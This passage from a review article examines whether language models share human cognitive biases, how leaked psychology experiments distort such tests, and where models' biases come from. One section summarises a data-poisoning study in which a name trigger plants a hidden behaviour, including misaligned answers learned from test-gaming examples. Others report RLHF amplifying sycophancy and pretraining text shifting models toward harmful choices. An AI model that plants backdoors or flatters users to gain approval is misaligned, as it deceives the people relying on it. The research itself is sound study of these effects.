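ImplicitMemBench and the experiment by Kolling and colleagues test only in-context learning. Other studies examine lasting associations that models acquire in training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares Pavlov's bell to short cues that trigger reasoning in models that have only been pretrained. Fixing just the first two tokens of such a model's response can bring its performance close to that of a version trained further with reinforcement learning.

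*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes a controlled experiment on training. It adapts a famous experiment in which one dog could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks whatever it did. Schulz had two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, play a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose.

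The copies whose choices mattered chose B and then A in 99% of their games, while their partners did so in 15%. Both received a small penalty for choosing B first, which helps explain why the partners avoided it. In all eight pairs, the copy whose choices mattered also learned a later task faster. In a second experiment, both copies in each pair trained on identical prewritten answers, and the copy whose rewards depended on those answers still learned a new task faster. These experiments test instrumental learning and don't measure manipulation. But they isolate the effect of linking rewards to responses, as an unpaired control isolates the effect of linking a signal to an event.

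Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) come closer to classical conditioning in *Homeopathic Learning*, although they study data poisoning, in which somebody adds training examples that give a model a hidden behaviour. Their main experiment used the name Michael as the neutral signal. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts containing that name. The lists contained no German.

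Training the original model on these lists alone had no visible effect. But Clarke and colleagues also trained it on a mix of these lists and many clean ones, which were written without the German instruction for prompts that didn't mention Michael. The trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name. Adding harmless data also made the poisoned examples more effective in other experiments they ran.

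| Behaviour when the signal is present | Poisoned examples alone | With contrasting clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| An image classifier mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The second behaviour came from training on outdated bird names, and a lenient model judged the answers. The third came from training on examples of gaming a test, but the model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before this training. The effect on misalignment is therefore real but much smaller than the others.

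These experiments include several of the controls that ImplicitMemBench lacks. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples in the German experiment, the model never answered in German in any of nine versions. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instructions also eliminated the effect, and more training on the poisoned lists didn't reproduce it. The clean examples therefore have to show the same task without the name or the behaviour.

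Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always occur together, so the regression can't separate their effects and puts nearly all the weight on the task. In the clean data, the task occurs without the behaviour, which shifts the weight to the name. Clarke and colleagues mention the Rescorla-Wagner rule only as an analogy, in their discussion of related work, and don't fit it to their results.

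The analogy is good. Suppose the task has a learning rate of 0.30 and the name, a much weaker signal, has a learning rate of 0.01. If every trial contains both and produces the behaviour, their strengths eventually add up to 1 in a ratio of 30 to 1, so the name has a strength of about 0.03. If these trials instead alternate with clean ones, in which the task appears alone, without the behaviour, the task keeps losing the strength it gains, and the name's strength reaches about 0.95 after 500 pairs of trials.

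The two explanations differ on whether the order of the examples matters. If all the clean examples came after all the poisoned ones, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would leave the name's strength at 0.03, because the name would be absent while the task lost its strength. A regression on the whole data set would give the same result in any order. Clarke and colleagues mixed the examples, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. They also found that a second model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German without any clean data when there were enough poisoned examples. Neither explanation accounts for this.

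Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and an image classifier, so it is uncertain how strong the effect would be in a leading model. The effect still matters for measuring susceptibility because a test can miss it. An experimenter who trained Qwen3-8B only on the poisoned lists, or tested the finished model only on prompts without the name, would have found no German.

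## Whether models have read the experiments

A test can also mislead if the experiment, its materials or its result appeared in the model's training data, for example in textbooks or on websites. This problem, called leakage, is separate from the biases that a model picks up from ordinary human writing.

According to the circularity objection, a model that makes the same choices in the disease problem as Tversky and Kahneman's students may be repeating what it learned from its training text, with no general tendency to be swayed by wording. The human result would then be both the standard for comparison and the source of the model's answers, so a match would not be independent evidence that the model shares the bias.

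How much evidence remains depends on how often the model answers from memory. Let r be the share of its answers that come from recall, and assume that these always match the human result. For the other answers, let a be the probability of a human-like answer from a model with the bias, and b the probability from a model without it. A human-like answer is then more likely from a biased model than from an unbiased one by a factor of

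$$\frac{r+(1-r)\,a}{r+(1-r)\,b}$$

If a is 80% and b is 10%, the factor is 8 when the model recalls none of its answers, 1.6 when it recalls half of them, and 1.1 when it recalls 90%.

The objection is weaker when models' results differ from people's. For example, recall of human data can't explain why the order of two browser tabs in ABxLab swayed GPT-4.1 Nano much more than it swayed people.

### How leakage can hide a bias

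Textbooks usually explain the mistake as well as reporting it. A model that has read the explanation may answer both versions of the disease problem alike but still be swayed by the wording of an unfamiliar insurance offer. The same page can make a model look more or less biased, depending on whether the model reproduces the participants' choices or the textbook's advice. Researchers can't correct for leakage by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because they don't know the direction of the error.

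Testing a model only on familiar material can hide a weakness. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested models on the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Examples on the web mostly use a shift of three. In December 2024, GPT-4o decoded all the English texts with a shift of three, but only 68% of those with a shift of nine and 28% of nonsense texts with a shift of three. Musawi and Lu attribute the gaps to leakage, but some of the drop on nonsense texts may have another cause, since language models make more errors when writing improbable strings even without leakage.

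In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used classic psychology experiments to look for both kinds of error. Bose ran each experiment with the textbook materials and with invented ones, such as strings of symbols in place of Asch's lines. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The main subject was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Effect in gpt-oss-120B | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
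|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong majority | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing (gap between wordings, in points) | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring (0 = no effect, 1 = repeats the anchor) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost (continuing because of past spending, in points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchoring is the clearest case of familiar materials concealing an effect. The model could answer the textbook questions from memory, so the anchor did not change its answers. When Bose asked about invented goods, the model nearly always gave the anchor as its answer. Bose acknowledges that this may be sensible, because the anchor was then the only relevant number in the prompt. Still, textbook questions alone would have been a poor guide to how a suggested price affects the model's answers about an unfamiliar product.

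Conformity had the opposite problem, because one model conformed strongly when the prompt named the experiment and not at all in the same task without the name. The model may have taken the name as an instruction, since the prompt said that it was taking part in a replication of "the Asch conformity experiment". It often stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group. It also conformed more than twice as often as the students in Asch's experiment, so it exaggerated their behaviour rather than reproducing the published rate. Two Llama models hardly reacted to the name.

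### The dispute over emergent conventions

Bose's experiments have a known result for each individual. Researchers disagree about whether leakage into training data also undermines experiments on groups of models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had models play the naming game, in which two players each pick a name, gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Players met different partners and saw only their own history, yet whole populations came to agree on one name, which the researchers called an emergent social convention.

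*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that nobody can tell whether the models coordinated as people do or reproduced what their training text says about coordination games, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. To show that recall was possible, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether the rules resembled anything in social science, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but the models did less well at predicting the outcome for the whole group.

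Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because its structure would still be recognisable. Researchers could invent a completely new game, but they would also need a new and interesting account of how people behave in it. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data.

In their published *Reply*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models treated the game as having a single opponent. A model that followed the strategy it recommended would keep the first name that worked, and since different pairs start with different names, the population would never agree on one. A small group that stuck to another name could also overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the models were following a script towards a fixed outcome. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned an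 agreed name for another even without such a group.

Barrie and Törnberg show that recall could explain the models' individual choices, but not that it does. Their questions can't separate memory from reasoning because the prompt states the payoffs, so someone who had never heard of coordination games could work out that a choice worth 100 points is worth repeating. The reply shows that the models were not just recalling how such games end. The best evidence is the spontaneous changes of name, since a model that relied on such recall would predict that agreement lasts. But the reply doesn't show where the individual models' habit of repeating successful choices came from.

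The reply's defence also doesn't extend to most bias tests. A model can't learn which name will win by reading about the naming game, but it can learn exactly what people chose by reading about the disease problem. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that there is a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models attributed their choices to published research.

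For classic bias items, Barrie and Törnberg are right that a model's agreement with people does little to explain its answers. But a well-chosen experiment can separate explanations that fit the same earlier observations. Bose's version of the Asch task, which doesn't name the experiment, does this to some extent. The change in gpt-oss-120B's behaviour suggests that it had learned what participants in the experiment are supposed to do, yet it never conformed when shown the textbook lines without the experiment's name.

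People may have read the experiments too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that, in coordination games, economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

### An audit of 21 models

Evidence that models have learned particular tests is better for personality questionnaires than for bias experiments. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 models could recall the items in four widely used questionnaires on personality, values and morals, score them correctly, and produce a requested score.

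| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | None for a model that has never seen the items |
| Match items to traits (1 = perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| State the points for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
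| Produce a requested score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread. The results for GPT-5 support this well, because it recalled items far more closely than a general description would allow, but the average model did no better than a general description. The average model's high score for matching items to traits is also weak evidence, since anyone who understands the words can guess that an item about being reserved measures extraversion.

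A model also needs little prior knowledge of a questionnaire to produce a requested score. A job applicant who wants to look sociable can agree with every statement about enjoying parties without having seen the questionnaire before. The audit shows that models can steer their scores, which is a problem for anyone who takes their self-descriptions at face value. It doesn't show that they do so when nobody asks, a question Han and colleagues leave to later research.

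### How rarely studies use new scenarios

One way to avoid recall is to compare models with people on scenarios that no model can have read. Hullman, Broska and colleagues reviewed how researchers justify using models in place of human participants in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). They found that few studies check whether the test materials might be in the training data, and few use new scenarios. They cite a count in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions of new data with people's.

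*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of 53 studies used data that the models could not have seen. One of those three, by Hewitt and colleagues, also asked people to make predictions. The figure of one in 53 is easy to misread because it counts only studies that did both.

Hewitt and colleagues' study covered 70 preregistered experiments in the United States. On a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 91% and laypeople scored 84%. The experiments appear to have been new to GPT-4. If they were, a model can match human results without having read them. But the study tested GPT-4's predictions of other people's responses, not its own choices.

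Hullman and colleagues describe another large comparison that simple recall explains poorly. Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published experiments on models, which reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But where the original studies had found no significant effect in people, models produced one up to 83% of the time. A model that remembered the published results would have reproduced those null results too. Models may instead have learned that psychology experiments usually find an effect. Their answers also tend to vary less than people's, so smaller differences reach significance.

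Leakage matters most when researchers want to generalise from a test to new problems. In *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) show that a model's test result is biased if the tested items are more likely than others to be in its training data and the model performs differently on items it was trained on. Suppose a model agrees with people on 90% of the items in its training data and 50% of other items. If 80% of the test items are in its training data, it will score 82% on the test but only 50% on new problems.

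Hullman and colleagues describe a way to get a valid estimate even if a model has memorised some items. The researcher lists every scenario of interest and tests people and the model on a random sample from the list. For example, 20 products, ten anchors and five wordings make 1,000 anchoring questions. A random 100 would give a fair estimate for all of them because, apart from chance, items the model has read would be as common in the sample as on the list. However, the result applies only to those 1,000 questions.

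### Causal judgements without familiar words

Researchers can also take a published human experiment and remove the content that a model might recognise. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, did this with a task on causes, using published answers from 48 students at New York University as the human baseline. In the task, two independent causes can each produce the same effect, much as rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water. Psychologists call this explaining away, and Dettki and colleagues measure it as

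$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler off}) - P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler on})$$

People explain away too little, and the students' figure was only about 0.1. People also tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely, even when they know nothing about the effect and are told the causes are independent. Most of the more than 20 models explained away much more than the students and treated the causes as independent.

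To make models rely less on background knowledge, Dettki and colleagues replaced meaningful names such as "interest rates" with random ten-character strings. In other versions, they added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way throughout, so its answers did not depend on familiar wording. Smaller and older models changed more, though many were more consistent when they wrote out their reasoning.

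This is good evidence that training on human text doesn't always give a model human biases, even on a published task. But the result might still be explained by models having learned the general principle in training. Statistics textbooks teach explaining away, and using random strings as names doesn't hide the problem, because the prompt still states that either cause can bring about the effect. Dettki and colleagues also have no human answers for the altered versions, and people might reason differently about meaningless names too. It also isn't clear that the models did better than people, since the task gives no base rates and people may reasonably allow for causes that the instructions don't mention.

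### Checks on the test materials

The most obvious check is to write new items, but models may later be trained on them. Musawi and Lu note that developers may continue training a model after its announced cutoff date, and that new items can differ from old ones in difficulty. Testing a commercial model may also expose the items to its developer. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have leaked 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by running them through its products. They recommend open models whose developers released the weights before the test materials existed. This rules out leakage of the items but not of the experimental design, since a disease problem rewritten about floods is still recognisable as a framing experiment.

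Changing the surface details of an old test item has a similar weakness, and it can also change the task. In one of Bose's conditions, the prompt named the Asch experiment and told the model that it valued group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed 46% of the time when the task used lines, as in the original experiment, and 4% when it used symbols. This difference looks like recall of the original. The comparison is imperfect, because some of Llama's answers on the symbol task were wrong even without a majority.

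Rewording a famous problem can remove more than a model's recall of it, as the Linda problem shows. People read a description of a politically active woman named Linda and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made fewer such errors when meaningless codes replaced the trigger words. The codes may have stopped the models from recognising the problem. They also broke the association between the description and the word "feminist", and that association could produce the error even in a model that had never read about the Linda problem.

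Altered items can also lack a human baseline. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested models on the trolley problem, a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, and on a version retold as a story about an air crash. Most of the models answered the two versions differently, but people might do the same.

A more direct check is to change an item so that the remembered answer is wrong. Ludwig and colleagues mention a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed on (7/5)x + 31. A sunk cost problem could similarly be changed so that continuing the project is profitable. A model that has only learned to abandon such projects would then choose wrongly. However, a wrong answer could also come from misreading the problem or poor arithmetic. The method doesn't work for the disease problem, because neither programme is the correct choice.

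### Checks on what the model knows

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the experiment, but an empty result is not conclusive. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed the training samples that contained text a model had completed word for word, then trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed some of the removed text exactly, often because near-copies or shorter overlapping passages remained.

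Researchers can test whether a closed model has read a text by giving it the first half and checking whether it completes the rest. Ludwig and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o with 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress, and it completed 344 exactly. Asking a model to disregard what it has read does not solve the problem. When they told GPT-4o to ignore anything later than the bill's date, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, the same kind of instruction raised the number from 60 to 73.

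Ludwig and colleagues add that a model may benefit from a text it can't reproduce, so its failure to complete the text doesn't rule out leakage. Accurate answers don't prove leakage either. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Different checks can also disagree. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied several checks to six models and a well-known set of knowledge questions. A web search suggested that professional and humanities subjects were the most exposed, whereas a test in which models guessed missing parts of the questions suggested that science and mathematics were.

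It is easy to ask a model whether it has read an experiment, but the model may answer with a plausible guess. *CresOWLve* (2026) used a stricter test of whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen certain puzzles. It first gave the model only altered copies of each puzzle, to find out which answer positions the model tended not to choose. It then put the original in one of those positions. The model's choices strongly suggested that it had seen the originals, although it may have chosen them simply because they read more naturally than the altered copies.

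Recognising an experiment is also different from copying its result, as Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found in *Machine Spirits*. They gave 15 models a market experiment from 2008 in which six traders repeatedly predict the price of an asset. The predictions determine the price:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{average prediction} + 3}{1.05}$$

The asset's fundamental value is 60, and the price is also 60 if everyone predicts 60. Human traders often pushed the price far above that. When asked directly, o3, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash all identified the original paper, but none correctly gave the peak price of its bubbles, which was near 1,000. Models that identified the paper still behaved differently from one another. In markets made up of copies of one model, o3 produced bubbles as people had, while prices stayed at or near 60 with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

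Saxena and colleagues also searched the models' written reasons for words that might indicate recall. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in o3's 1,800 justifications, mostly where the model was working out how to earn more, not how to imitate people. A word count alone would have greatly exaggerated the leakage, and it could also miss real cases. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which the instructions had not given it, and finding this required reading what it wrote. Even careful reading can miss leakage, because a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer.

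Qwen3-14B behaved most like the human traders and showed no sign of leakage in either check. It produced bubbles in all 20 markets when it could reason before answering, and in none of 40 when Saxena and colleagues switched its reasoning off. The weights were the same in both cases, so any memory of the 2008 paper could not have produced the bubbles by itself.

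## Training experiments on where the biases come from

A language model can inherit a bias from ordinary human writing or from people's ratings of its answers. For example, a model whose training data includes no experiments on market bubbles has still been trained on a lot of text by people who bought shares because prices were rising. Such inherited biases make comparisons with people circular even when the experiments themselves haven't leaked into the training data.

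House prices show how this could happen. Suppose buyers anchor on asking prices, so sellers who ask too much tend to get too much. Text about house sales will then contain many high asking prices followed by high sale prices. A model that learns to predict this text will give high estimates after high asking prices, whatever mental process caused the buyers' bias. Its estimates would match people's because it learned from the results of their bias, so the match would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

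An agent that moves towards inflated asking prices will overpay regardless of where it learned to do so. A bias inherited from ordinary text may even be a bigger problem than one that comes from test questions leaking into the training data. A model that has only memorised the disease problem may handle an unfamiliar insurance offer well, but a habit learned from millions of ordinary texts probably extends to new cases.

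Human text is only one possible source of the biases. Instruction data, the example answers used in fine-tuning, could also teach a bias, and so could raters who prefer biased answers. Chance plays a part too, because a random seed determines the order of the training examples and some of the starting weights. The architecture, or design of the network, could favour certain answers whatever text the model is trained on. People and models could also develop the same biases separately, by adapting to the same statistics of the world.

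### Biases that need no human text

The best evidence that architecture is a source of bias comes from work on the order of items. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch only on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. Models that had to recall a whole list usually started with its first items, as people tend to, while models that had to recall only the last few items favoured the most recent ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks remembered the middle of the list worst, which is also the human pattern.

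The preference for the beginning depended on the network's design. An older kind of network that also processes text in order showed it, but T5, which can look at the whole list at once, was about equally likely to start anywhere. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports the preference in another kind of network trained without human data. The task also mattered in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), where the weak middle appeared only when the training examples favoured both ends.

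*Bias by Necessity* (2026) points out that people remember first items well partly because they rehearse them. These networks don't rehearse, so people and models can show a similar order effect without the models inheriting it from people or sharing a mechanism with them. It is less clear how much these memory experiments explain choices, such as GPT-4.1 Nano's strong preference for the first browser tab.

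Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested whether biases could arise through separate adaptation. They trained a very small language model, with about 10 million weights, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. One version of the training data used numbers at realistic frequencies, with many small amounts of money and few large ones, while another used all numbers equally often.

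When numbers appeared in the training data at realistic frequencies, the model's internal activity for amounts and probabilities followed curves like those of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risks. For example, the curve for money was steeper for losses than for gains. The curves looked less human when all numbers were equally common. Zhu and colleagues also used the model's activity to predict people's choices between gambles. Their predictions explained 70.8% of the variance in a large data set, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory.

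This shows that human-like curves can arise without training on human sentences, but not that the model has human biases. The model made no choices. Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression to predict people's choices from the model's activity, and the version trained on data with equally common numbers did almost as well (69.3%). They also used English phrases to set how often each probability appeared, so a trace of human language remained in the training data.

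### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

Fine-tuning a pretrained "base" model into an assistant can make its biases more visible. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases. The decoy effect is a shift towards a product when a clearly worse version of it is added to the options. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure gain. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The paper scores each model's susceptibility to these biases, and a score of 0.24 means 24 percentage points.

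| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

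The decoy results were more mixed. A decoy made Flan-T5 choose the cheaper product 20 percentage points more often but the more expensive one 18 points less often. The second result is weak evidence about susceptibility, because Flan-T5 already chose the expensive product nearly every time without a decoy.

A base model's low score may also mean that it isn't really answering the question. In the decoy tests, GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. When Itzhak and colleagues put unrelated examples of the question format in the prompt, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's original score. The other base models they tested this way still scored low. So tuning may have revealed a tendency that was already there, at least in Mistral.

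The same study contains some early evidence on model size. The 11-billion-weight Flan-T5 scored higher than the 3-billion version on three of five bias measures and lower on two. One of the lower scores is misleading, because the larger model accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Its score fell because its acceptance of invalid arguments about made-up objects rose even more, which narrowed the difference between the two rates. Among the GPT-3 models, belief bias rose as logical accuracy improved, but GPT-4 was both more accurate and less biased than the GPT-3.5 models.

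Later results on anchoring are mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a comparison of 11 models in which larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible, and another study in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models. It isn't safe to assume that a bias will disappear or grow in the next larger model.

### Two models swap instruction data

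If tuning only reveals biases, a model should keep roughly the same biases when tuned on different instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using OLMo-7B and T5-11B and 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' test.

They first measured the effect of chance by fine-tuning each model three times on its original instruction data with different seeds. Some scores changed a lot between runs. For example, OLMo's score for status quo bias was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averaging the runs gave steadier scores, which correlated moderately with those of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

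The second step was cross-tuning, in which each model trained on the other's instruction data. OLMo's original data set was Tulu-2, which contains conversations with an assistant, and T5's was Flan, which contains single questions from over a thousand language tasks. Using three seeds for each combination of model and data set produced 12 tuned models. The scores below are averages over the three seeds.

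| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing, belief bias and anchoring depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. Loss aversion depended more on the instruction data, though its scores varied a lot between seeds. To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect,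 compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping.

Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is a weak separation, and instruction data also had a significant effect in a finer analysis of individual scenarios. The experiment may also understate that effect because, to save computation, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained only a small set of added weights. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.44 on framing and 0.50 on belief bias, far above the 0.11 and 0.10 of their versions, so more training on the same data might have moved the biases further.

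A larger problem for the inheritance claim is that "pretraining" covers more than human text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and T5's design showed no preference for the beginning of a list. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six fully fine-tuned models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike in design, so architecture is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But a test of inheritance requires changing the pretraining text, and they did not do that.

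The simple inheritance account also predicts that models' biases will run in the same direction as humans'. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven recent models, and all seven showed anchoring in the human direction but framing in the opposite direction. The framing result is a puzzle for the account but doesn't refute it, because later training may have overcorrected an inherited framing effect, and the study used only five items per bias.

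### Cues in base models

Two 2026 studies with overlapping authors reach different conclusions about whether base models are easily swayed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) counted how often models abandoned a correct answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is C". Base Llama 3.1 8B did so 11 times, and its tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed a similar gap, but base Qwen2.5 7B switched more often than its tuned version. The July study attributed the susceptibility largely to tuning.

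In October, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) identified a flaw in such comparisons. Most base models can hardly answer questions in chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When the questions were plain text, base models often switched answers. Across six models, tuning significantly lowered the rate of switching in four and raised it in one. This flaw probably explains much of the July result.

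The October study also shows that tuning can produce a bias absent from the instruction data. After tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, base Llama 3.1 switched its answers in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The parts of the network responsible for the switching seem to exist before tuning. In three of five models, resetting eight attention units reversed 69 to 92% of the switches across four kinds of cue.

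Tuning still affects how strong the bias is. Two assistants built from the same base Llama differed in susceptibility by 15 to 16 percentage points. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, raised susceptibility in 12 of 13 comparisons. This stage didn't use human ratings, so they can't directly explain the increase. These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the eight units played only a modest role in free-form answers.

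### How ratings can enlarge a bias

Ratings are the most direct way for people to pass their preferences on to a language model. A "reward model" learns to predict which of two answers raters prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing ratings in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A model trained on such ratings can learn to agree with its user without training on any text about conformity.

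*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process in an idealised case with unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation. Suppose that two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and that a share p of raters prefer the agreeing one. Under the usual model of ratings, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

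The developer sets β, which determines how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If 60% of raters prefer agreement and β is 1, a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 60% of the time afterwards. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise 58-fold and the model agrees 98% of the time. Training can thus greatly amplify a mild human preference. Because the size of an inherited bias depends partly on β, it would match the human figure only by coincidence.

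The content of the comparisons also matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed two related 32-billion-parameter OLMo models through training. One developed a bias towards harmless options when it was trained on comparisons of chat answers, while the other, which was trained on comparisons of reasoning at the same stage, never did.

A reward model's biases may not all come from its raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most reward models gave common words higher scores, which resembles people's tendency to like familiar things. But developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which already assign common words higher probability, so the bias may predate the ratings. *BA-DPO* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by giving simulated raters known biases towards certain names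 and starting with a model that uses each group of names equally often. Any bias in the trained model must therefore come from the ratings.

### Changing the pretraining text

A few experiments have changed models' pretraining data, though they study social bias or how AI systems behave, not anchoring or framing. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models on text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less, so the toxic content itself contributed to the bias.

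In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text about AI systems. They then asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant, between a well-behaved action and a harmful one.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
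| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described situations like those in the main questions but not the separate ones, so only the good examples affected the model's choices in new situations. The differences partly survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Pretraining text can therefore shape a model's choices, but these documents showed how AI systems behave, and a model might not copy the mistakes of human shoppers in the same way.

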